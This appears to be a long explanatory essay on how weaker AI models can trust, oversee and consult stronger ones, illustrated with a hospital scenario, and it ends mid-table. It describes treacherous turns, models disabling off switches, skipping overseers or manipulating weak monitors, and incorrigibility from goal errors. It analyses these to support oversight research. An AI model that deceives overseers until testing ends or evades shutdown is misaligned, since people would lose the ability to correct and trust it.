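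Trusting an expert on every decision is also a demanding standard. The on-site model may have grounds to trust the hosted model about antibiotics but not about surgery.

### What a track record can show

The on-site model also needs evidence of which systems are experts, which none of these principles provides. The usual evidence is a record of calibrated answers. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If the hosted model has been calibrated on thousands of ordinary prescriptions, the on-site model has good reason to trust its answer on the next one.

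But a calibrated record can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the hosted model answers 10,000 questions with 99% confidence and gets 100 wrong, which is perfect calibration. Those errors include all 20 questions about a rare drug interaction, but its error rate on the rest is 0.8%, which keeps the overall rate at 1%.

The hospital could keep a separate record for the rare cases, but it would learn from it slowly. To be 95% confident that the hosted model makes a fatal mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies of a given kind, the hospital would need to see about 30,000 of them in a row without a fatal mistake. At one emergency a week, this would take more than 500 years. The old record also might no longer apply after an update to the hosted model.

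A stronger system can also find options that have no track record. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. In what they call the extremal form, a score tracks the real goal well among ordinary options but fails among the unusual ones that a powerful search finds, often with little warning. When a hosted model picks the best of ten familiar treatment plans, its choice resembles those in its record. If it searches through millions and returns one that no physician has ever written, its record is much weaker evidence about the result, though finding such plans may be one of the main reasons to consult it.

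One remedy is *quantilization*, which limits how hard a system optimises. The hospital could take past plans that its own physicians wrote for similar patients, have the hosted model score them, and pick one at random from the top 5%. If the scores are too high by 0.002 on average across all the plans, the chosen plan's score is too high by at most 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 on average, even if all the error is in the top 5%. The general bound is c/f, where c is the average error across all the plans and f is the fraction kept. But someone still has to establish c, and the hospital cannot use any plan that its physicians would not have thought of.

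A good record is weakest as evidence against the possibility that a system is behaving well in order to be trusted. Suppose the hospital starts out 60% confident that the hosted model is competent and shares its goals, 35% that it is careless, and 5% that it has other goals and will behave well until it gets more power. A long flawless record practically rules out carelessness. But the other two possibilities would both produce a flawless record, so their ratio stays at 60 to 5, and the probability that the model has other goals rises from 5% to about 8%. The hospital is right to be more confident in the model overall, but more flawless cases of the same kind cannot lower that 8%.

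The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system changes its behaviour a "treacherous turn". As Demski and Garrabrant note, an adversary would not want to start manipulating until testing is over. To tell the two possibilities apart, the hospital needs evidence that would differ between them, such as what behaviour the model's training rewarded or what the model does when it cannot detect that it is being tested.

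### Systems that learn

Today's language models don't act only on formal proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop one of them from trusting another. Critics of this research have made a similar point about people, who predict and trust one another and their own future selves without proving anything. Defenders reply that ordinary reasoning is good enough for one decision but may not be for a system that rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error after a million rewrites is about 63%.

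Both sides seem right about different cases. A hospital that consults a hosted model about a dose needs much less than proof, and it can stop consulting the model if things go badly. The proof results matter more for an AI that builds its own successors, where an early mistake could carry through to every later version, but they apply directly only if the AI demands proof before it acts. For software and mathematics, a weaker system can also ask for a formal proof of a particular result and check it with a program, which is the line-by-line check that Weaver's agent found tedious.

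The results about experts and track records apply more directly to learned systems, since they don't depend on how a system reaches its answers. For the same reason, they leave out the kind of knowledge Deep Blue's programmers had. The programmers had written the search and could see that it was looking for winning moves. A hosted language model's procedure for choosing an antibiotic developed during training, and nobody wrote it. The hospital can ask how the provider trained and tested the model, but most of the answers will come from the provider, which benefits if the hospital trusts it.

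## Why would a stronger system accept direction from a weaker one?

Until now the hosted model has had to accept the on-site model's refusals because only the on-site model could place orders. Suppose the hospital gives the hosted model direct access to the ordering system but tells it to wait for the on-site model's approval. The hosted model knows more medicine and could skip the check. Demski and Garrabrant describe the stronger system's problem as having to respect the goals of something less intelligent that is easy to manipulate and may not describe the world in the same terms.

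### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can take it immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Any overseer can take the human's place, including a weaker AI.

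If the overseer never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the overseer will allow the action only if it is good.

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the hosted model's plan is worth +10 with probability p > 1/2 and −10 otherwise, while stopping is worth 0. The overseer gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad.

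- Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e), because the overseer approves a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e.

Waiting is better than acting when 10(p − e) is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. (It is then also better than stopping, which only requires e to be below p.)

Since 1 − p is the hosted model's own chance of being wrong, the model should wait exactly when the overseer is less likely to be wrong. This is the earlier handover rule with the roles reversed and no penalty for asking. The overseer can be much worse at pharmacology, as long as it is better at judging this particular plan. It might judge the plan better because, for example, it has seen this morning's laboratory result.

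Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and an overseer can block it. If the system is 60% sure the action is good, deferring to the overseer is worthwhile even if the overseer errs up to 40% of the time. With an overseer that errs 20% of the time, deferring raises the expected value from 2 to 4. If the system is 95% sure, the limit falls to 5%, and deferring to the same overseer lowers the expected value from 9 to 7.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

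The limit also depends on the stakes. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, then at p = 0.95 the overseer can be wrong up to about 34% of the time and still be worth obeying. Even a confident system therefore has a reason to accept checks on actions that could do great harm.

### Deference that fades

Deference that rests on uncertainty weakens as the stronger system grows more confident. An overseer that errs 3% of the time is worth obeying when the stronger system is 95% sure of its plan, but not when it is 98% sure, because the overseer would then block more good plans than bad ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

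Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system with more doubt than the evidence supports has a stronger incentive to keep its off switch but is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

A common objection to this approach, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a real system has a fourth option. It can avoid being stopped, learn what people want by observing them, and then decide for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Berkeley centre of Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors.

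Suppose the hosted model is 60% sure of its plan and the overseer errs 20% of the time, so waiting for the overseer is worth 4. If the model could instead study the hospital's records until it could judge the plan with only a 5% chance of error, that would be worth 5.5. It would then prefer that nobody stop it while it studied, and once it had learned everything it could, it would have no more reason to ask the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then choose.

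Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that once a system has correctly learned what people want, it doesn't need to defer to them. This seems right, but the system can learn the right goal only if that goal is among those it considers. Suppose the hosted model assumes that the hospital wants either the shortest stays or the lowest costs, when the hospital actually wants patients to recover well. After thousands of cases, the model will settle on whichever of the two fits better, grow more confident in it with more evidence of the same kind, and treat refusals that fit neither as the overseer's mistakes.

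*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can cause this. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of systems that learn a person's goals by interacting with that person. In Carey's game, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and advises the system, but there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

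In the 5% of games where the sign error and the bad case coincide, the system takes the risky action whatever the human says, which lowers the average result across all games by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to stop when told to, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky action anyway. That is worth 1 in the 90% of games where the system works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

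Even the hard-coded version fails if the system can avoid the point at which the human could stop it. Carey also considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working well. If the reward equals what the system expects to receive by continuing, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button leads it to do so. Carey chose these numbers to show that the failure is possible, so they don't show how often it would occur. But they undermine the idea that uncertainty alone is enough of a safeguard, since people want an off switch mainly for when something else in the system has gone wrong.

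### Doubts that never run out

One reply is to give the system doubts that no observation can remove. But deference in the off-switch game depends on the overseer's decision being informative. If the system believes it can learn nothing about the right goal from refusals, it has no reason to wait for them and will act on an average of the goals it considers possible. If it can learn from them, its doubts will shrink.

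A more modest version of this reply assumes that new doubts keep arising, because every patient is different, the hospital's policies change, and the on-site model sees results that the hosted model has not seen. The hosted model could keep deferring for years on this basis. However, it would defer only when it recognised that it might be missing something, so this would not help with an error like the one in Carey's game.

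### Deference as a commitment

The other reply is to make deference a commitment that doesn't depend on its expected payoff. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it goes along with what its creators see as corrections, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist them. Among other things, it should shut down when told to, have no incentive to prevent or provoke the instruction, and ensure that any systems it creates also obey. The paper analysed several proposals and concluded that nobody had yet shown any of them to meet all these requirements.

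A commitment to wait makes sense when the hospital has less confidence in the hosted model than the model has in itself. Suppose the model is 99% sure of its plan and the overseer errs 5% of the time. By the model's estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4. But the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has misunderstood its goals, in which case only half its plans are good. This lowers the chance that the plan is good to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. On that estimate, acting is worth 8.82 and waiting is worth 8.91, so the hospital wants the model to wait. A model that decides by its own estimate of expected value will act anyway, unless it is committed to waiting.

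*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward over time cannot meet all five of the paper's corrigibility requirements in every environment where it could be shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper instead proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority. The agent compares its options on safety first and considers its task only to choose among equally safe options, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for resisting shutdown.

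*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another proposal, by Thornley, for an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent cares about what happens while it is running but has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. It would not need to be uncertain about its goals.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify, with a main system that has no incentive to remove it. Fewer things would then have to work. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. It is also unclear how to guarantee a strict order of priorities in language models, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Developers' written rules on obedience express a similar commitment, but the model has to learn to follow them.

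Commitments also have a drawback. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, a system that works out what they want can do better for them than one that follows their literal instructions. But the system needs a good model of what they want, and if the hospital knew that the hosted model had one, it would have much less need for a commitment.

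### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

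| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This policy does better because she can infer from being asked that the code is the newer kind, and because the older code does fairly little harm when it fails. So a system may have reason to bypass an overseer even when the overseer shares its goals and makes no reasoning errors.

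Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision. But a better-informed overseer doesn't always get more deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions.

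Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is a reason for the hospital to have the hosted model send its full evidence along with its plan. However, the result assumes that the overseer can make perfect use of what it receives, and a much weaker model may not understand the evidence.

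*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system that learns people's goals will shut down when it should. One is that the system has access to what the human has observed. The hosted model doesn't meet this condition, because the on-site model withholds part of the patient's record to protect privacy. The hosted model may therefore treat a refusal based on a test result it never received as a mistake.

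Garber and colleagues model a one-round game in which both sides have the same goals and asking carries no penalty. They leave open how often their surprising cases occur in practice.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions where asking carries a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust or check. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks.

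Overman and Bayati give two conditions under which more autonomy for the agent does not harm the overseer. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single shared function captures how much either side gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. The overseer must also not benefit from being asked, beyond what the shared function captures. A company that charged a fee for each review might break this condition. If both conditions hold, the overseer does not lose whenever the agent gains by switching from asking to acting at some step.

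Giving the two sides the same reward is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the result almost true by definition. The versions for sides with different interests are more useful. If the two sides' total values never differ by more than δ, any switch that raises the agent's total value by more than 2δ also benefits the overseer. Another version limits the overseer's loss to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private part of either side's reward at each step and γ is the weight on the future. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4, or 400 times the private part, so small differences in interests can add up over a long task.

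Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play the agent and the overseer in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. The experiment shows that two models can learn when oversight is needed, but not that a weak overseer can judge well, because the rules guaranteed a safe step whenever the agent asked and the overseer checked. Both sides also started from the same model, so there was no capability gap at the start.

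### When the overseer is another AI

One clear advantage of an AI overseer is that consulting it takes little time. When the hosted model is 95% sure of its plan, even a perfect overseer adds only 0.5 to the plan's value. A physician's time might be worth more than that, but a few seconds of the on-site model's time probably would not be.

The on-site model's main disadvantage as a check is that it may make the same mistakes as the stronger hosted model, especially if the two learned from similar data. Suppose 90% of the hosted model's plans are good, so acting without approval is worth 8. In tests on plans from other sources, the on-site model rejects 2% of good plans and approves 5% of bad ones. If it did as well on the hosted model's plans, waiting for its approval would be worth 8.77. But the hosted model's bad plans are ones it misjudged, and a similar model may misjudge them too. If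 the on-site model approves 80% of them, waiting is worth 8.02, barely more than acting without approval.

A physician who rejects 5% of good plans and approves 30% of bad ones would look worse in the same tests. But if those rates also hold for the hosted model's plans, waiting for the physician is worth 8.25. So the hospital should measure an overseer's error rate on the plans that overseer will check. It should also value an overseer that has different information or training. Experiments are needed to find out how well weak overseers do in practice.

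The stronger system can also influence what the overseer decides. In the off-switch game it has no reason to mislead the overseer, because the two share a goal. But a hosted model with a mistaken goal could follow the rule about waiting and still get a bad plan approved by making it sound convincing. Feng and colleagues' experiments showed that fluent wrong answers can easily mislead a small model.

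An AI overseer's authority also comes from people. In the original game, the human's refusal is good evidence because the robot is trying to satisfy her own preferences. The on-site model's refusal is only evidence of what the hospital wants, which the model may have misunderstood. If a physician is wrong 5% of the time, and the on-site model independently misjudges what the physician would say 10% of the time, it will be wrong 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of the time. A hosted model that is 90% sure of its plan, and cares only about expected payoff, would obey the physician and ignore the on-site model.

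A commitment to defer can close this gap, but it has to specify whom the hosted model defers to. If the hospital has authorised the on-site model to stop treatment plans, the hosted model can treat its refusals as the hospital's own. If the on-site model approves a drug without the hospital's authorisation to do so, the hosted model still lacks permission and should ask a physician. Obeying a refusal is usually safer than obeying an approval, since it normally leaves the patient no worse off than before. But the game's assumption that stopping is worth 0 can fail, for example if the on-site model orders a stop halfway through an infusion that the patient needs.

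## Do current models know when to ask a stronger model?

The evidence so far suggests that current models only partly know when to ask a stronger model. Whether to ask should depend on how likely the weaker model is to be right, how likely the stronger one is to be right, and what asking costs. Current models tend to ask more often when they are less sure of their own answers. But many of them hardly react to the other two factors, and some ask more often once asking has a cost.

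### Routers, cascades and advisors

Developers have three main ways to bring a stronger model into a task.

A router picks a model before any work starts, and that model does the whole job. This uses less compute because only one model runs, but the router has to choose based on the question alone. In the hospital, a request to review a patient's antibiotic may look the same whether the patient's kidneys are healthy or failing.

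In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the large model takes over if a separate program, or the small model itself, gives that answer a low score. Early cascades such as FrugalGPT (2023) used this method to cut the cost of answering queries. The decision to use the large model is based on an actual answer, but rejected answers still cost money, and wrong answers that score well still get through.

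With an advisor, the small model stays in charge of the task and can ask for guidance several times. It can therefore get help after finding new information, for instance after opening the laboratory results. But the small model usually has to pick the right moment to ask.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

The advisor tool that Anthropic launched in April 2026 lets the executor decide when to ask for advice but not what to ask, because the request it sends is empty. Anthropic's server then gives the advisor the whole transcript: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice, which can influence everything the executor does, though the advisor takes no actions itself.

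The product has changed since the launch. Developers can read advice from Claude Opus 4.8, but advice from the newer Opus 5.5 comes back encrypted and only the executor receives the text, so a developer may be unable to find out why the executor changed course. The advisor must also be at least as capable as the executor. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, a guide for its programming agent Claude Code, suggests pairing two Opus models when an independent check matters more than cost.

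At launch, Anthropic reported that using Opus 4.6 as an advisor raised the score of its small model, Haiku 4.5, from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of hard questions that require searching the web. With an advisor, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. Adding a second model can save money if a good plan spares the model doing the task enough steps.

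The Sonnet result is hard to interpret because, according to the footnotes, the two runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet alone used extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Sonnet with an advisor did not, and it also had special instructions for coding. Turning off thinking could therefore account for some of the saving. The Haiku comparison is cleaner, since thinking was off in both runs and neither used the special instructions. Each run made only one attempt per problem, but with 1,266 problems, chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 21.5 points. This is good evidence that advice helps a weak model on hard questions, but it doesn't show that Haiku asks at the right moments.

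According to Anthropic's documentation, executors tend to ask the stronger model for help too rarely on coding tasks unless their instructions push them to. A short reminder after the first turn raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. But on tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least the seventh turn to ask, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

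A stricter instruction, to ask before changing any file, raised Haiku's coding score by about 7.5 points but lowered its web research score by about 4. A similar instruction helped Opus on tasks where it had been asking too little, but it also made Opus ask on tasks that needed no planning, and the net effect on a mixed workload was roughly zero. These results come from a vendor's internal tests with few published details, though the vendor sells the tool and so has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to time the requests well.

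### Does asking follow the expected gain?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict four kinds of recorded human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

Most prompts included a hint with a known accuracy, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. If a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, the handover rule puts the best threshold at 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The basic prompts didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself, but the models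 differed enormously:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, based on the line fitted to its choices, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. If a hospital replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept the same instructions, its physicians might have far more cases to review.

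The researchers also removed the hint to estimate how accurate each model believed itself to be. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did with a 90% hint, they counted it as believing itself 90% accurate. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for particular conditions were as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

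In these tests, the person's decision counted as the correct answer, so escalating could never produce a mistake. A stronger model can be wrong, and a system that consults one has to take this into account. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each of which the model could answer itself or refer to an expert. The prompt stated that the expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time and listed a fee and a penalty for waiting. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one earned nothing, whoever gave it. By the handover rule, if the expert is right 80% of the time and the fee and penalty total 0.1 points, a model should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%.

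At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 points, even if the expert was right. A model that answered by itself and got the question wrong scored 0, so asking was always a mistake, however unsure the model was. All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%.

The seven models also responded poorly to smaller changes. Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 points, but four of the models asked 12 to 14 points more often. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. All seven did ask more on questions where they were less confident. They behaved much like the screening model that sends every uncertain case to the doctor, regardless of whether the doctor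 would do better.

The models did not consult the expert far more often when it was right 95% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, as they should have if they were optimizing only for correct answers and ignoring the points. That explanation therefore doesn't fit their behavior, although it would explain why they consulted the expert at a loss.

Difficulty combining the numbers explains more. In a separate test by You and colleagues that had no knowledge questions, all seven models could tell which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5% of the time. But when given the two accuracies and the cost of asking, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, while always asking or never asking would score 50%. When given the two expected scores directly, they chose the better action 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

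The seven models also had their reasoning mode switched off and had to reply with a single digit, so they couldn't work through the question before answering, which probably matters a lot. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Qwen3.5-9B made the best choice for a four-to-one cost ratio 62.0% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this only to 63.9%, and letting it reason left it at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told the costs and allowed more reasoning.

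A reasoning model would therefore probably do better than the seven models. But the problem extends beyond those seven. In a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time when asking guaranteed a loss, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. The models answered in different formats and with different settings, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

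### Training models to ask

Both groups also trained models to choose better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the chance of error by its cost, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not seen in training. But it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, it made up a figure, typically 75% to 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its choices were still right about 84% of the time overall, because the exact accuracy hardly matters at extreme cost ratios, but at a ratio of four to one they were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

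In the consultation task, fine-tuning three models cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But it also made their choices vary more between offers of equal value, such as an expert who is right 80% of the time for no points and one who is right 90% of the time for 0.1 points. Putting the expected scores into the prompt had a worse side effect, lowering the accuracy of three models' own answers to a set of science questions by 5.6 to 35.6 points in one version of the test.

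You et al. got better results by leaving the models unchanged and letting a simple program decide when to use help. Eight models answered trivia questions and could request an answer from Qwen3-32B. A program that chose between the same two answers by comparing their expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models earned through their own choices. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence on each question. Much of the gain therefore probably came from declining help when the penalty for it outweighed the expected benefit, which takes very little self-knowledge.

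### Letting something else decide

The same idea can work on longer tasks. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) built a controller called ARIA that decides when an executor gets advice. It can step in before the executor's next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the system delivers its result. At each point, its decision depends on how far along the task is, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the executor has already had advice, but not on the executor's confidence. For each of the 24 possible situations, ARIA learns from completed tasks whether asking was worthwhile, counting a success as 1 and subtracting a small penalty for each consultation.

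The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 50 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Router (RouteLLM) | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| Cascade (FrugalGPT) | 31.3% | $22.61 |
| Cascade (AutoMix) | 52.0% | $59.68 |
| Advisor, at random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 |
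| Advisor, when the orchestrator chose | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Advisor, by fixed rules | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| Advisor, when ARIA chose | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models at less than half of Pro's cost. The AutoMix cascade solved slightly more tasks than ARIA but cost more than using Pro for everything. When the system's own orchestrator chose when to request advice, it made only 0.41 requests per task, 77% of them in the last third of the work. ARIA made 2.78 requests per task. Random timing used nearly as many requests as ARIA but had a solve rate 20 points lower, so timing mattered as well as the amount of advice.

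ARIA's advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the fixed rules did as well as ARIA. These rules followed Anthropic's recommendations to ask near the start, near the end and when stuck. ARIA closed 44% of the gap on Terminal-Bench and 81% on a customer-service benchmark. It had to learn a separate policy for each benchmark, and Sowietzki and colleagues tested only one pair of models in one agent framework.

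Even with good timing, the executor sometimes received relevant advice and did not act on it, which was the main reason for 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on programming tasks.

*LEASH* avoids this by handing the task itself to the stronger model when the small model's internal state resembles its past failures. The system checks that state when the instruction arrives and after every action. After a handover, the small model still works out what it would do next at every third step. If its internal state then resembles a past failure, the system discards the stronger model's planned action and has that model think again with more effort.

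Wang and colleagues report that *LEASH*, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, completed 73.66% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 alone completed 72.90%, and the small model alone completed 37.40%. *LEASH* cost 19.2% less than Opus 5 alone. The saving was modest partly because *LEASH* handed over 64.1% of the tasks and Opus 5 also planned every task and checked its progress. The warning signal during a task was weak. For the two small models with published figures, it distinguished a step in a failed part of a task from one in a successful part about 58% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

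Without the monitoring after handover, success fell to 67.94%, a difference of 15 tasks out of the 262 that the published percentages imply. The small model's interventions cannot explain all of that difference. Only 5 of the 15 came from the 31 tasks where the small model intervened. Another 7 came from tasks that *LEASH* handed over but where the small model never intervened, so they must have another explanation, such as ordinary variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the interventions. They also tested *LEASH* only on computer tasks.

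*BaRe-Mem* tracks how good each of several advisers is at different kinds of question, and gives more weight to those with a good record on questions like the current one. Neither ARIA nor *LEASH* tracks this for the stronger model. *BaRe-Mem* also estimates how reliable the consulting model is by itself, so that the model can decline to consult.

The option to decline was necessary. When Feng and colleagues kept the weighting but forced the model to consult every time, it did worse than working alone once most of the advice was misleading. *BaRe-Mem*'s estimates of the gain from consulting were also fairly accurate. Consulting helped more where the predicted gain was larger, and it stopped helping at about the point where the predicted gain reached zero. The models in the consultation task failed to follow this gain.

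But *BaRe-Mem* judges the advisers' reliability from the content of their answers, so it has to get those answers first. It can protect a model from bad advice, but it doesn't save the cost of asking for it. It also needs some verified answers to learn from, but feedback on about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough for a clear improvement.

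## Do mixed teams of models make good use of their strongest member?

Mixed teams of models usually score about as well as their strongest member when they discuss questions that have one right answer. When they have to agree on a ranking, where members can compromise, the team can do much worse than its best-informed member, even if everyone knows which model that is.

Suppose a hospital consults four models about a patient's treatment: the on-site model, the hosted model, one that came with the pharmacy software and a small one trained on drug interactions. If they discuss the case as equals and then vote, the hosted model has one vote in four, so its knowledge helps the patient only if it persuades some of the others.

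### Teams without a leader

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested mixed teams of four models. Each model answered alone, and then the four talked for four rounds, speaking in random order. The team's answer was the majority choice among their final answers.

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by how much they would help survivors of a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in an expert ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. In the third task, the team ranks four candidates for student president. The facts that every member has lead to the wrong ranking, so the team also needs facts that only some members have.

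The researchers made one member an expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. All the members were copies of the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, so the expert's advantage was mainly better information, like that of the on-site model on the morning when only it has the patient's laboratory result.

The researchers then told the whole team who the expert was. Their instructions were to start from the expert's complete ranking, to change it only for a clear reason, and not to average. The teams still made far more errors than the expert did alone:

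| Task (average error, lower is better) | Expert alone | Team with one known expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 14.8 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 20.0 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion does little harm by itself. The errors appear when three members know less than the fourth. Telling the team who the expert was cut the error from 6.1 to 4.6 in the election task but made almost no difference in the two survival tasks. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams reliably reach their expert's level once they know who the expert is.

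The researchers also divided the expert information among the four members and told the team who knew what. On the Moon task, the teams' error was on average 110% higher than that of a single model with all the information. On the election task it was 17% higher, which could be due to chance. But no member of these teams had all the information, so the figures measure how well a team pools its knowledge rather than how well it uses its best member.

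### Questions with one right answer

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The strongest member was GPT-5 on MMLU Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500. The researchers named an expert for each question in one condition but not in another.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Strongest member alone | At least one member right |
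|---|---|---|---|---|---|
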